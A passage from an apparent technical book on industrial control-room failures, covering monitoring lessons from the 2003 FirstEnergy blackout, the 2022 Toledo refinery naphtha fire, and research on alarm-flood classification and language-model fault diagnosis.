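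An independent display lets operators see the plant without going through the monitor. Many grid control rooms had a large wall map showing which lines were in service, but FirstEnergy's did not. It had paper charts of line loadings, but the same computers drove them, and when the servers failed the pens kept drawing flat lines at the last valid value. The few charts connected directly to instruments kept working, but they mostly showed frequency, from which operators could learn little that day. An independent display helps only if it has its own data source, it shows something that changes in an emergency, and operators look at it.

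Comparing FirstEnergy's alarm log with a second source could have exposed the failure at 14:27, when AEP's equipment at the other end of a shared line recorded a trip that the log did not contain. Software could have flagged the mismatch within seconds. The same kind of comparison would also catch some of an AI supervisor's errors of judgement, provided that the second source does not share the AI's data or model. A second copy of the same AI would probably repeat its mistakes, much as FirstEnergy's backup server inherited the stalled program. Safety engineers keep protective layers independent of one another for the same reason.

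Operators cannot tell which of two conflicting reports is right just by comparing them. At 15:56 PJM warned that the Sammis–Star line was above its emergency limit, but FirstEnergy could not confirm it. PJM was using a limit of 1,076 megavolt-amperes and FirstEnergy was using 1,310. Earlier, a tree-trimming crew had seen a line touch a tree but named the wrong line, and the operator could see power flowing on the one they named. A practical rule is to treat any contradiction as a possible failure of the monitor until someone has checked the underlying readings. Without such a rule, people tend to trust their own screens, which is a form of automation bias.

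The result of a health check also has to reach the right person. When FirstEnergy's servers failed, they automatically paged only the computer staff, who began repairing them but did not warn the control room.

### What changed afterwards

In February 2004 NERC gave FirstEnergy until 30 June to install all known fixes for XA/21, provide an overview display, and run contingency analysis automatically every ten minutes. The company also had to write a procedure for telling operators when they had lost a critical function. MISO had to make its state estimator run reliably every ten minutes, and the estimator was fully operational by the time the Task Force reported that spring. GE had already sent its patch to every XA/21 customer.

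The Task Force also wanted broader measures, including yearly independent testing and certification of energy management systems, and tools for operators to monitor the health of their own computers. FERC, the federal energy regulator, set out a reliability policy in response in 2004, according to *Power Blackout*, its list of the steps it took. Reliability standards were voluntary until 2005, when Congress provided for mandatory ones.

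A specific rule against FirstEnergy's kind of failure did not take effect until 2018, when the reliability standard TOP-010-1(i) began requiring transmission operators to have a monitor that notifies control room staff when the alarm processor fails. The standard also requires procedures for dealing with poor data and poor analysis, the problems MISO had that afternoon.

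## The Toledo refinery fire of 2022

On the evening of 20 September 2022, two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, were draining a drum at BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio, when vapour from the liquid caught fire. Both died of their burns. One was an outside operator, and the other, a trainee, had stayed after the day shift to help. The fire and the events leading up to it caused about $597 million in damage and lost use.

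Unlike FirstEnergy's operators in 2003, the board operators at Toledo had working alarms and knew that the plant was in trouble, but they didn't realize that they were filling the drum with naphtha themselves. CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) traces the accident to a valve adjustment the previous evening, almost 24 hours earlier.

### How the trouble spread

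The refinery's crude tower separated crude oil by boiling point. Naphtha left the top as vapour and condensed in an overhead drum. From there it could go to storage, to a hydrotreater that removed sulphur, or to a gas plant, where it washed sulphur compounds out of a gas stream in an absorber tower. The cleaned gas went to the fuel gas drum, which supplied the refinery's furnaces and boilers and normally held only vapour.

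At about 19:10 on 19 September, a board operator partly closed the valve that drains water from the overhead drum, to send more water to another unit. The water rose until it spilled into the naphtha outlet. BP had replaced the water-level instrument that summer, and the new one read 69 percent at the level where the old one had read 100. Nobody had told the operators about the difference, so the drum would have appeared to have almost a third of its range left.

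The water upset the gas plant and sent surges of liquid through the heat exchangers ahead of the hydrotreater. A relief valve there opened at about 03:20, and the night crew got it closed. After 07:00 a second relief valve began to open and shut rapidly, which shook the pipework violently. A small drain line broke off at 08:12 and released about 29 tonnes of naphtha. Outside operators sprayed it with water, and it did not ignite. The crew shut down the hydrotreater and bypassed the gas plant but kept the crude unit running.

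All the naphtha now had to go to storage through one control valve, which was large enough for steady running but not for an upset. The tower's pressure exceeded the lowest setting of its relief valves 11 times before the night shift took over.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:56 | To reduce the naphtha, a board operator starts cutting out light crude, about a third of the feed; heavy crude replaces it |
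| About 17:30 | Tower temperatures start to climb, and more vapour goes overhead |
| 17:41 | The overhead drum reaches 89 percent; a board operator opens the valve to the bypassed gas plant |
| 17:53 | High-level alarms sound on the absorber tower |
| 18:06 | A board operator shelves them |
| 18:09 | Naphtha starts flowing from the absorber into the fuel gas drum |
| 18:10 | The fuel gas drum's high-level alarms sound |
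| 18:16 | A board operator asks outside operators to check the drum |
| 18:17 | They start draining it to the flare system and the sewer |
| 18:20 | Naphtha reaches a furnace, which gives off black smoke |
| 18:27 | The refinery coordinator orders a shutdown |
| 18:32–18:38 | The brothers open more valves, which release naphtha onto the ground |
| 18:46 | The vapour ignites, probably at the crude unit's furnace |
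| 19:04 | A board operator closes the valve to the gas plant |

At 17:41, the board operators were trying to keep the overhead drum from overfilling. Its level had risen from 65 to 89 percent in less than two minutes, and if it overfilled, liquid could reach a compressor and shut down another unit. A feed drum beyond the gas plant was only 36 percent full, so they decided to store the excess there. But the day shift had closed the valve at the bottom of the absorber at 13:30, and the night shift didn't know. The naphtha filled the absorber up to its gas inlet, then flowed backwards through the inlet into the bypass line and on to the fuel gas drum.

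### 3,712 alarms at one console

The alarm counts cover a single console, which served the crude unit, the hydrotreater, the gas plant and several neighbouring systems. One board operator normally ran it, but that night there were two, one with six years' experience and one who had worked alone in the control room for less than a month.

Between 06:50 and 18:49, the console received 3,712 alarms. That was an average of about 52 every ten minutes, or 5.2 times the flood threshold of 10. In the worst ten minutes of the night shift, it received 281 alarms, 28 times the threshold.

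These multiples assume one operator. If the two night-shift operators shared the alarms equally, the peak was 14 times the threshold, or about 140 alarms each, still above the 100 that EEMUA calls excessive. The 12-hour average falls less, to about 4.4 times, because the second operator was present for only the last two hours. The peak resembles the one at Milford Haven, but the Toledo flood lasted more than twice as long. Only four of the 72 periods were at or below the threshold.

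The alarm flood probably delayed the response to the rising level in the fuel gas drum. The drum's high-level alarm had a high priority and its own colour, yet six minutes passed before a board operator radioed the outside crew, and about 50 more alarms arrived in that time. Naphtha filled the measured part of the drum in about seven minutes, so the delay used up nearly all the time the alarm was supposed to give operators to respond. One operator told the CSB that "almost everything's in manual and alarms are still just pouring in".

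The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes was for high flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum, and at one point it sounded 22 times in a minute. It showed the route the naphtha was taking, but CSB found no sign that anyone in the control room acted on it.

The CSB concludes that less burdened operators might have found the source and closed the valve. That is plausible, but the alarm flood does not fully explain the accident. A board operator saw the absorber's high-level alarms and shelved them. The operators were filling the gas plant on purpose, so a high level there would not have surprised them. A shorter alarm list would have given them more time to think, but they would still have believed that the gas plant was a safe place to put naphtha.

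### A rare combination with a precedent

CSB chairperson Steve Owens said in *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* (2024) that "nearly everything that could go wrong did go wrong". By 17:41, there were six abnormal conditions at the refinery.

| Condition | Since | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plant bypass fully open, with the absorber's gas inlet still open | 08:09 | Connected the absorber to the fuel gas drum |
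| Hydrotreater shut down | About 08:15 | Removed one outlet for naphtha |
| Absorber's bottom outlet closed | 13:30 | Made the absorber fill faster |
| Storage valve fully open | 13:37 | Left no spare capacity to storage |
| No light crude in the feed | 17:11 | Sent a surge of vapour overhead |
| Naphtha valve to the gas plant open | 17:41 | Let naphtha into the absorber |

These six conditions were related, so multiplying their separate probabilities would have badly underestimated the risk. Six unrelated conditions that each occurred on one day in a hundred would coincide once in a trillion days. At Toledo, the pipe failure led the crew to shut down the hydrotreater and bypass the gas plant, which left storage as the only outlet. A board operator cut the light crude because of the lack of outlets, and the surge that followed led to the opening of the last valve.

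The path to the fuel gas drum dated from October 2018, when BP started up the gas plant to reduce sulphur emissions. An early design would have closed the naphtha valve automatically when the absorber's level was high, but in 2016 the project team deleted this function, which a project note described as "good design" but not a required protection. The first hazard studies considered that the absorber might overfill, but not that naphtha might leave through the gas inlet and reach the fuel gas drum.

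Once the plant was running, high gas flows upset a vessel downstream of the absorber, so the refinery kept the bypass partly open. In May 2019 it replaced the manual bypass valve with one the control system could adjust. The team that reviewed the change decided backflow was not a concern.

It happened six months later, on 13 November 2019. A boiler tripped during a cold spell and the whole refinery lost steam, including the steam that drove the only available pump on the overhead drum. As the drum filled, a board operator opened the same naphtha valve to the gas plant. Naphtha backed up through the bypass into the fuel gas drum, even though the absorber's bottom outlet was open. That time the operators closed the naphtha valve before any liquid reached the furnaces.

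BP's investigators recorded the overflow, but their two actions dealt only with ice-like deposits that had blocked another tower. Neither of two hazard reviews considered the incident. The crude unit's review, which covered the fuel gas drum, had been finished before it happened, and the team that reviewed the gas plant in February 2020 left it out because the drum belonged to the crude unit's review. The 2020 team did recognise that the absorber could overflow into the drum, but it relied on relief valves, automatic furnace shutdowns and operators responding to alarms, none of which would stop the flow of naphtha automatically.

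The combination was rare, but its central part had occurred less than three years earlier. The refinery had not effectively passed this experience on to its board or outside operators.

### What the brothers may have thought was in the drum

The liquid in the fuel gas drum was usually a solution of water and amine, a chemical that refineries use to remove hydrogen sulphide from gas. The solution does not burn, but it can give off the poisonous hydrogen sulphide it has absorbed. The night supervisor and others believed they were draining this solution. CSB concludes that the brothers, who wore breathing apparatus and hosed the liquid towards a drain, may have believed the same. Nobody had told the outside crew about the naphtha valve.

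The drum's two level instruments held a clue. One used radar, which finds the liquid surface whatever the liquid is. The other measured the pressure of the liquid and converted it to a level, on the assumption that the liquid was amine solution. Naphtha is lighter, so when it filled the measured range, the second instrument should have shown

100% × (0.67 ÷ 0.998) ≈ 67%,

where 0.67 is the density of the naphtha relative to water and 0.998 is the density the instrument assumed. It did stop at about 67 percent, while the radar instrument showed a full range. Together, the two readings meant that the liquid was much lighter than amine solution. In 2019 the same instruments had read about 65 and 100 percent.

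The second instrument became misleading at 18:32, when the brothers opened a small valve on its piping and the reading dropped to zero. The drum was still full, but a board operator radioed that the level might have started to fall.

Draining the drum by the safe route, a line to the flare system, could not have kept up with the inflow. The line could carry about 9,800 barrels a day, and more than 18,700 were flowing towards the drum. The refinery had a general rule never to drain material onto the ground, but no procedure for a high level in this drum. Such a procedure could have required the board operators to find and stop the source of the flow before sending anyone to drain the drum.

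### Who could have stopped the unit

BP's written rules gave every worker the right to stop unsafe work, and some operating procedures gave qualified operators full authority to shut down a unit. In practice, people waited for someone else to decide. At 07:48 outside operators asked to bypass the shaking heat exchangers. The refinery coordinator, who was in charge of the control room, was trying to lower the pressure in other ways and did not agree until 07:55. At 07:54 a leak had appeared, too close to the bypass valve for anyone to reach the valve.

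The best opportunity to stop the crude unit came in the afternoon. By 15:00 the tower had exceeded its relief pressure eight times. Between about 15:00 and 16:00, three superintendents discussed shutting the unit down or putting it into circulation, which means stopping the feed and keeping the oil already in the unit moving at a lower temperature. They decided to do neither for the time being, but to lower the furnace temperature to steady the tower. One participant wrote an email summarising the outcome but never sent it. The night board operator's handover instructions were to restore the tower's cooling flows.

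The night coordinator told the CSB that he had never seen the refinery run in that configuration and had no technical guidance for it. One board operator considered the evening's trouble a "normal upset". The refinery had no simulator for the crude tower, so many operators first learned to handle such upsets on the running plant. The coordinator ordered the shutdown seven minutes after the first furnace began to smoke, but the valve feeding naphtha to the gas plant stayed open for another 37 minutes.

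The refinery's written rules therefore permitted stopping, but there was no agreed point at which stopping became the expected choice. Its policy on abnormal situations defined them so narrowly that the day's events did not count, and the policy served mainly to approve continued operation in an unusual mode. After the fire, the new owner wrote a procedure that sets pressure limits for shutting down the tower or putting it into circulation. CSB calculates that following this procedure would have stopped the crude unit before noon. A rule written after an accident will fit that accident, but setting a limit on how often a tower may reach its relief pressure would have taken little foresight.

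### Where an AI monitor could have helped

The CSB did not consider AI, but its timeline shows what information a monitor would have had. The first chance to detect a problem was the water in the overhead drum. A model trained on the drum's history might have missed it, because nearly all the past readings came from the old instrument, on which 69 percent was safe. A monitor that compared flows with levels could have done better. At 23:45, more than three hours before the first relief valve opened, the level stopped rising although the drain valve was still partly closed, which suggested that water was leaving by another route.

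The cut in light crude offered another opportunity, because the new mixture took about 40 minutes to reach the tower. A digital twin, a simulation continually updated to match the plant, might have predicted the surge in time for the operator to reverse the change. But it would have had to be accurate for a tower with disturbed cooling and only one naphtha outlet, and the plant had seldom if ever run in that state. CSB suggests the simpler protection of controls that allow the crude mixture to change only in small steps.

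At 17:41 an advisory system would have had less than two minutes to warn against opening the naphtha valve. A warning that morning that the bypassed gas plant was still open to the fuel gas drum would have been more useful. A fixed rule would have been more dependable than either warning. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, noted in its citations that the refinery's own bypass procedure required the naphtha valve to stay closed, and the control system could have enforced this. The automatic closure that designers deleted in 2016 would have been a second defence, since the absorber's alarms sounded 16 minutes before the overflow. Either safeguard might have led to the compressor trip that the operators wanted to avoid, but a trip would have been far less serious than a fire.

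An AI able to operate the controls might not have chosen better than the operators. If its owners had set it to protect the compressor, and its model did not include backflow through the gas inlet, it could well have responded to the same empty feed drum by opening the same valve.

Filtering the alarms would not have been straightforward either. The alarm for flow into the fuel gas drum repeated often, so software that treated frequent repetition as a sign of a useless alarm would have hidden it. A deadband might have reduced it to a single entry, which would have helped if that entry had stayed near the top of the list.

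The case for an AI monitor is strongest in the last half-hour. By 18:16 the mismatch between the two level instruments indicated a light liquid, and the open valves showed where it was probably coming from. At 18:30 a gas detector near the drum passed its alarm limit. A configuration error had disabled its alarm in the control room, but the reading still appeared on the console. A monitor that read the measurements rather than relying on alarms could have detected both signs and warned that the drum probably contained naphtha. Someone would still have had to close the valve and warn the brothers by radio while 48 or more alarms were arriving in the control room every ten minutes.

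An AI monitor would have helped less at the afternoon meeting. A list of the tower's pressure peaks might have shown the superintendents how unstable the tower was. But they already knew enough to discuss a shutdown, and they had no set limit at which they were required to order one.

### What CSB asked for

The CSB made seven recommendations. Four went to the refinery's new owner, Ohio Refining Company, and covered automatic protection against overfilling, a broader policy on abnormal situations, clearer authority to stop work, and control of alarm floods. Two were requests to the American Petroleum Institute for guidance on overfilling, and the last was the request to ISA for alarm flood targets.

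The company adopted EEMUA's guidance on alarm floods for the period after an upset. It now analyses floods daily as well as monthly, and logs every case when a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. Its process control team reviews each entry and decides what to change. The company also reviewed its alarms, and CSB said this significantly improved the performance of the crude unit's console. CSB closed the recommendation in December 2024 but gave no alarm counts, so it is hard to judge how the console would perform in another upset like the one in 2022.

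CSB closed the stop-work recommendation in May 2025. Its *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025 44* (2025) describes a procedure, written with the union's help, that gives abnormal situations as an example of when to consider stopping work. The report also describes refresher training every two years. On the same day, CSB accepted an alternative to the policy it had requested on abnormal situations, as Messer (2025) recorded in *Board Action Report*.

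To prevent overfilling, the refinery fitted the fuel gas drum with an automatic drain to the flare system and an alarm that sounds when its level instruments disagree, and it limited how far the naphtha valve to the gas plant can open. CSB's *Status Change Summary ORC (BP Husky R1) O ARAR* lists the recommendation on automatic protection as open. After the Texas City explosion of 2005, CSB had asked BP for automatic protection against overfilling and for displays comparing the flows into and out of a tower, but the absorber at Toledo had neither. The American Petroleum Institute had still not finished its general guidance on preventing such overflows in July 2026, when CSB's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2026 49* (2026) listed the recommendation for it as open.

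## Algorithms that classify alarm floods and name the cause

The naphtha overflow at Toledo in 2022 closely resembled the one in 2019, and software with a record of the earlier upset might have recognised it. Several research groups have built programs that compare incoming alarms with past floods and show the operator the closest match and its cause. These programs work rather well when an upset repeats itself, but identifying the causes is much harder when two or three familiar faults occur together for the first time.

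### Aligning two floods

One method comes from biology, where the Smith-Waterman algorithm finds the stretches in which two genetic sequences match best. To compare floods, engineers treat each alarm name as a letter. In the example below, a match adds 1 to the score, a mismatch costs 0.6, and skipping an alarm in either flood costs 0.4. If aᵢ is the i-th alarm of a past flood and bⱼ the j-th alarm of a new one, the best score for a stretch ending at those two alarms is

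H(i, j) = max { 0, H(i−1, j−1) + s(aᵢ, bⱼ), H(i−1, j) − 0.4, H(i, j−1) − 0.4 },

where s is 1 if the names are the same and −0.6 if they differ, and H is 0 before either flood begins. The 0 in the brackets lets a match start anywhere.

In the example of the drum whose pump stops, the alarms in the past flood were, in order, pump stopped (P), drum level high (L), flow to the column low (F) and column level low (C). In the new flood, the same four alarms arrive in the order P, F, L, C.

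| Past flood (down), new flood (across) | P | F | L | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| L | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| F | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The entry for the two L's is 1.6, because the entry diagonally before it is 0.6 and the match adds 1. The highest score in the table is 2.2. Tracing back from it gives one best alignment, which matches P, skips F in the new flood, matches L, skips F in the past flood, and matches C. Two identical floods of four alarms would score 4, so the similarity is 2.2 ÷ 4, or 55 percent.

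That is low for two floods with the same cause, when the only difference is that L and F changed places. In 2013 researchers adapted the algorithm to tolerate such swaps when the alarms are close in time. Their version is still a common benchmark, according to Manca and Fay (2024), in *Convolutional kernel-based classification of industrial alarm floods*. The pair score becomes

s = −0.6 + 1.6 × e^(−d² ÷ 2σ²),

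where d is the time, in the past flood, between alarm aᵢ and the nearest alarm with the same name as bⱼ. The engineer chooses σ, which sets how much the timing may vary. If L and F were one second apart and σ is two seconds, each swapped pair scores 0.81 instead of −0.6. The total rises to 3.62 and the similarity to 91 percent.

The same tolerance can hide a second fault. Suppose the pump stops, and a cooling failure then adds alarms Q and R, so the new flood is P, L, F, C, Q, R. Its first four alarms match the past flood exactly, so the score is 4, and dividing by the length of the shorter flood gives a similarity of 100 percent. Even if the alarms are interleaved as P, L, Q, F, R, C, two skips lower the score only to 3.2, or 80 percent. The software would correctly report the stopped pump but miss the cooling failure. Dividing by the longer length would lower the first result to 67 percent,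 but it would also lower the similarity of every flood that contains a few harmless extra alarms.

### Learning from labelled floods

A program that looks only for the most similar past flood repeats any mistake in that flood's label. Other classifiers use all the labelled floods to learn what distinguishes one kind of fault from another.

Manca and Fay compared five methods, including their own, on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant based on a real one, which researchers have used as a test case since 1993. The data contained 310 alarm sequences in 14 classes, with 3 to 48 examples each. A simple method that considers only which alarms sounded, not their order or number, correctly classified a median of 92.3 percent of complete sequences. Manca and Fay's method reached a median of 100 percent. It turns each alarm's history into a line that is high while the alarm is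 on and low while it is off. It then slides small numerical filters along these lines, some covering up to nine alarms at once, passes the results to ten linear classifiers, and combines their outputs. Its remaining mistakes came from confusing different combinations of similar faults.

But operators cannot wait for the complete sequence. With only the first ten minutes of alarms, the best four methods were right in 63 to 66 percent of cases, and they needed one to two hours to reach peak accuracy. By comparison, naphtha filled the measured part of the Toledo drum in about seven minutes.

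The simulated floods were also much milder than real ones. The 300 upsets produced 7,343 alarms, or about 24 each, with no chattering, while the Toledo console received 281 alarms in its worst ten minutes. A real flood would give a classifier more alarms early on, but many of them would be unrelated to the fault.

Tamascelli and colleagues borrowed a technique from language processing that learns which words tend to appear near each other. They trained a model for each category of fault on the alarms that accompany it. When a new flood starts, each model predicts which alarms belong with those already received, and the category whose model predicts best is the likely diagnosis. They also tested the method on Tennessee Eastman and call the results encouraging.

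### Working out which alarm caused which

A class label identifies a past fault, while a causal graph shows how alarms lead to one another. Its arrows run from each cause to its effects, so an operator can follow them back to the original cause.

Programs can learn such a graph from timing. Suppose the low-flow alarm normally sounds once in 100 minutes, but after a pump alarm its rate jumps to once in two minutes and then fades. A common model, the Hawkes process, describes the rate of alarm B at time t as

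rate of B = base rate + Σ strength(A→B) × e^(−decay × time since A),

with one term for each earlier alarm A. The program adjusts the strengths until the model fits the alarm log, and draws an arrow wherever the strength is clearly above zero.

The order of alarms can mislead an algorithm about the cause. If the flow alarm has a tight limit and the pump alarm has a delay, the flow alarm may always sound first, and the algorithm will draw the causal arrow from flow to pump, which is the wrong way. Manca and Fay note that alarm limits are arbitrary enough that the critical alarm may not sound first. The order can also mislead when two alarms share a cause. If a voltage dip always stops one pump a second before another, the first pump will appear to have stopped the second.

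Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LMT*, combined timing with the wording of the alarms. A language model read each alarm text without seeing any times, and rated how much it sounded like a trigger and how much like a symptom. These ratings gave a first estimate of the graph, which the time stamps then revised by Bayes' rule:

P(graph given times and text) ∝ P(times given graph) × P(graph given text).

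The wording alone would not be enough, because language models learn which events people usually describe together, whether or not one causes the other. The method is meant for short records. Xiao and colleagues point out that engineers often stop a system and diagnose it soon after an alarm, so few events accumulate. In their simulations, the method was especially useful with small samples.

Engineers can also draw the graph themselves. In *MFM-based alarm root-cause analysis and ranking for nuclear power plants*, Song, Reinartz and colleagues started from a model of what each part of the plant is for and reasoned back from the alarms to a ranked list of causes. This approach does not depend on past floods, so it can in principle handle a new combination of faults, provided the model contains the path by which they affect each other. The first hazard studies at Toledo missed the route from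 the absorber to the fuel gas drum, and a causal model drawn up by the same people at the same time would probably have missed it too.

### Why past floods run out

Suppose a plant has 200 possible faults. The number of pairs is

200 × 199 ÷ 2 = 19,900,

and the number of triples is

200 × 199 × 198 ÷ 6 = 1,313,400.

If the plant had a flood every day, each from a different pair of faults, seeing every pair once would take 54 years, and seeing every triple would take about 3,600. At Toledo, six abnormal conditions were present together, and 200 faults can form more than 82 billion sets of six. A classifier would also need several examples of each combination, because the same faults produce different alarms each time.

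These numbers somewhat overstate the problem. Many pairs of faults occur in unconnected parts of the plant and produce two familiar lists of alarms at once. Faults also cause one another, as at Toledo, so a limited number of sequences are far more likely than the rest. Simulation can fill part of the gap, since a computer can easily do 19,900 runs, but a simulator reproduces only the interactions its designers put into it.

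Records of real floods are hard to obtain because companies are reluctant to share them. Manca therefore published data for testing classifiers in *Nuclear Power Plant Alarm Dataset* (2024). Old floods also become less useful as a plant changes. A University of British Columbia thesis, *Enhanced clustering and classification*, describes a library that can start empty, grows with each new flood, and uses a "forgetting factor" to update its patterns. This suits a plant that is often modified, but a pattern that recurs only every few years, like Toledo's, may fade before it is needed.

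### Recognising an unfamiliar flood

An ordinary classifier divides its confidence among the classes it was trained on, so it assigns every input to one of them even when none fits. *Unsupervised detection and open-set classification of fast-ramped flexibility activation events* (2021) describes this problem in power distribution networks, where many kinds of event are rare and new ones appear when the network changes. In *Towards Open-Set Fault Diagnosis for Reactor Coolant Pumps under Unknown Fault Conditions*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) report that diagnostic models for nuclear plant pumps often fail to detect faults that were absent from their training data, especially when labelled data are scarce.

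The remedy is to let the program label unfamiliar floods "unknown". Manca and Fay's program does this by checking how its confidence is spread across the known classes. It might assign 95 percent to one class for a familiar flood, but 50 percent to one class and 40 percent to another for an unfamiliar one. The program compares this pattern with those of past floods that it classified correctly, and calculates how likely the new flood is to be an outlier. If that probability exceeds a chosen threshold, the program labels the flood "unknown".

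To test whether their program would reject unfamiliar floods, the researchers repeatedly removed one of the 14 classes from the training data. They averaged the share of familiar floods it named correctly and the share of unfamiliar ones it rejected. The program scored 94.7 percent at its best threshold, compared with 87.5 percent for the simple method that considers only which alarms sounded. If both shares were 94.7 percent, about one unfamiliar flood in 19 would still receive the name of a familiar fault.

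A plant should expect a result somewhat below the 94.7 percent, which was the best of 1,000 threshold settings tried on the test floods. The average over all settings was 87.9 percent. Engineers at a plant would have to choose the threshold without any unfamiliar floods to try it on. With the simple method they would have little room for error, because its score peaked at a threshold of 0.039 and its ability to reject unfamiliar floods fell sharply above 0.052.

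*Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) notes that calling a familiar fault unknown gives people more work, while the opposite error can lead them to take the wrong action. This favours a strict threshold for calling a fault familiar, but not one so strict that operators see "unknown" too often and stop reading it. An "unknown" result is useful because it alerts the crew that familiar remedies may not work. A plant could require them to respond by calling a senior person, or by reducing the feed while someone investigates, as the crew at Milford Haven could have done.

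### A simple rule and a language model

A language model's training text describes many faults that a given plant has never had, so the model might do better with unfamiliar floods. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Every Alarm Has a Cause*, tested this in October 2026 on telecom networks, whose control rooms also face bursts of alarms. They wrote a program that creates faults on maps of real networks, works out which alarms would follow, and records the true cause. In one version of the test, they gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 the alarms, the connections around the affected devices and a list of candidate causes. In another, the model could also query the network graph, for example to list a device's links or recent changes.

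| Method | First choice right, 200 incidents | Right within three choices | First choice right, 12 site power losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device with the earliest critical alarm | 65.0% | 65.0% | 0 |
| Language model | 60.0% | 67.0% | 0 |
| Language model with graph queries | 62.5% | 67.0% | 0 |
| Search of the network, using alarm times | 57.5% | 79.0% | 10 |
| Search of the network, ignoring times | 50.5% | 67.0% | 12 |

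The simple rule did best, but it beat the language model by only ten of the 200 incidents. With a sample that size, each percentage is uncertain by about 7 points either way, and the language model ran only once, so the test does not establish which is better. In this test, the model's general knowledge gave it no clear advantage over a rule that reads one field. Access to the graph also made little difference. In a smaller set of 40 incidents, the model queried the graph 263 times and still gave the same first answer in 38.

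Much of the rule's success comes from the severity label, since choosing the earliest alarm of any severity was right in only 42.5 percent of cases. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru acknowledge that their program may mark the true cause as critical more reliably than real equipment does.

On real alarms from a wireless network, the rule scored 77.3 percent over 4,539 bursts. That figure is less reliable than it looks because the network operator had not recorded the cause of each burst, so Mandarapu and Kunkunuru inferred it from a graph showing which types of alarm cause which others. They assumed that causes come before effects, which favours a rule that picks the earliest alarm. The task was also easier because the rule had to identify only a type of alarm, not the device at fault.

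We can probably infer little about process plants from these percentages. A failed network card usually reports its own failure, and the effects spread along the cables. In a refinery, a blocked line may raise no alarm of its own, controllers may hide the problem until a valve is fully open, and material recycled between vessels can carry a disturbance back to its source. Atkinson's experiment on alarm ratings suggested that even priorities may be a poor guide to what matters.

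The result on power losses is more relevant. A site without power cannot send an alarm, so every alarm in the burst comes from equipment that is still working. The simple rule and the language model chose only among devices that had raised alarms, and both failed all 12 times. The two searches succeeded because they also checked for sites whose devices had all gone silent together. The stuck valve at Milford Haven also raised no alarm, so sorting the alarms could not have found it.

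### Language models that explain a diagnosis

In most recent work, language models only explain what other software has found. *FaultExplainer* (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2024) used a statistical test to detect faults in the Tennessee Eastman process and pick out the measurements that had changed most. It then asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, for the cause. Their explanations were plausible even when the models had no list of past causes, but some contained invented details. The models also depended on the statistical test to choose the right measurements.

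In *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes*, Liang and Sin (2026) let a language model call on existing classifiers. If a single classifier's confidence was at least 95 percent, the language model reported its answer. Otherwise it ran a group of classifiers and listed the alternatives. On difficult faults, the single classifier was right 68.04 percent of the time and the group 73.67 percent. The wording of the report cannot improve that accuracy. In one example, the report named fault 15 with about 30 percent confidence and fault 21 with 29 percent. The true fault appeared only among the alternatives, but a second language model, used to grade the report, gave it full marks for quality. That grade is reasonable for a report that is honest about its uncertainty, but a high quality score does not show that the first-named fault is right.

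When a reading changes, the process may have changed, the instrument may have failed, or something may have corrupted the value on its way to the screen. These possibilities have to be told apart before anyone can diagnose the plant. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) tested conventional detectors and four language models on this problem, using 260 simulated incidents involving a tank level or a vessel temperature. The detectors identified the cause correctly in 90.0 percent of incidents. The language models were correct in 47 to 59 percent when given the same evidence without the detectors' verdict, and in 5 to 41 percent when given only the raw readings. All four were small models that run on a single graphics card, so the strongest current models might do considerably better.

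Klymenko therefore used the detectors to identify the cause and the models only to explain it. Software checked each explanation and replaced it with a standard text if it named a different cause, contained a number that was not in the evidence, or recommended a check that did not fit. Of 1,300 explanations, 1,296 passed. He read 50 of those and judged 46 faithful to the evidence. But the detectors had been wrong in 26 incidents, and every accepted explanation of those incidents repeated the wrong cause. An operator with automation bias may find such an error harder to question in a fluent sentence than in a bare code.

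*Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026) applies similar limits. Its language model turned entries from a structured description of a small modular plant into notes for operators, and a review found no invented equipment. Such notes are dependable for faults that engineers have already described, but those exclude most rare combinations. The language models in *OperAItor* (2026) and *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) can act on their diagnoses.

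### What a summary can hide

Vendors already sell software that condenses alarm floods, such as Emerson's *Ovation Alarm Insight Agent* (2026). At one minute per alarm, an operator needs an hour and 40 minutes to work through a flood of 100 alarms, but only a few seconds to read a correct summary saying that the pump has stopped and the drum is filling. The software does harm when it treats an alarm from a second fault as part of the first and hides it.

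Let B be the benefit of a correct summary, H the harm of hiding an alarm that mattered, and p the share of floods in which this happens. Hiding alarms pays off on average if

(1 − p) × B > p × H, or H ÷ B < (1 − p) ÷ p.

Suppose that one flood in five is an unfamiliar combination, and that the software mistakes 5.3 percent of those for familiar ones, as in Manca and Fay's best case. If the software hides an important alarm each time it makes this mistake, p is about 1.1 percent, and hiding alarms is worthwhile as long as the harm is less than 93 times the benefit. If the software mistakes 12.1 percent of them, the figure for the average threshold setting, the limit falls to about 40 times.

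Whether the harm stays below that limit depends on the alarm. If an automatic trip backs up the alarm, missing it usually leads to an unplanned shutdown. The absorber at Toledo had no such protection, and two people died. It therefore makes sense to decide for each alarm whether software may hide it, and not to allow this where the operator is the last effective protection. Grouping such an alarm under a heading is hardly safer than suppressing it, because few operators will have time to open the group during a flood.

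A summary can also go wrong when its diagnosis is right. In the drum example, the stopped pump causes the high level, so a program looking for causes would list the pump first and fold the level alarm beneath it. But with the outlet fully closed, the operator may have as little as 75 seconds after the level alarm before the reading goes off the scale. The summary has to show that deadline as well as the cause.

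Software could also list the alarms that its diagnosis does not explain. For the flood P, L, F, C, Q, R, it would report a stopped pump and list Q and R as unexplained, so the operator would see that something else was wrong even though the program could not identify it. This would not help if the second fault set off only alarms that the first would cause anyway. For example, a leak in the line to the column would also produce the low-flow alarm, but the program would count that alarm as explained by the stopped pump.

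## Language-model agents running a simulated chemical plant

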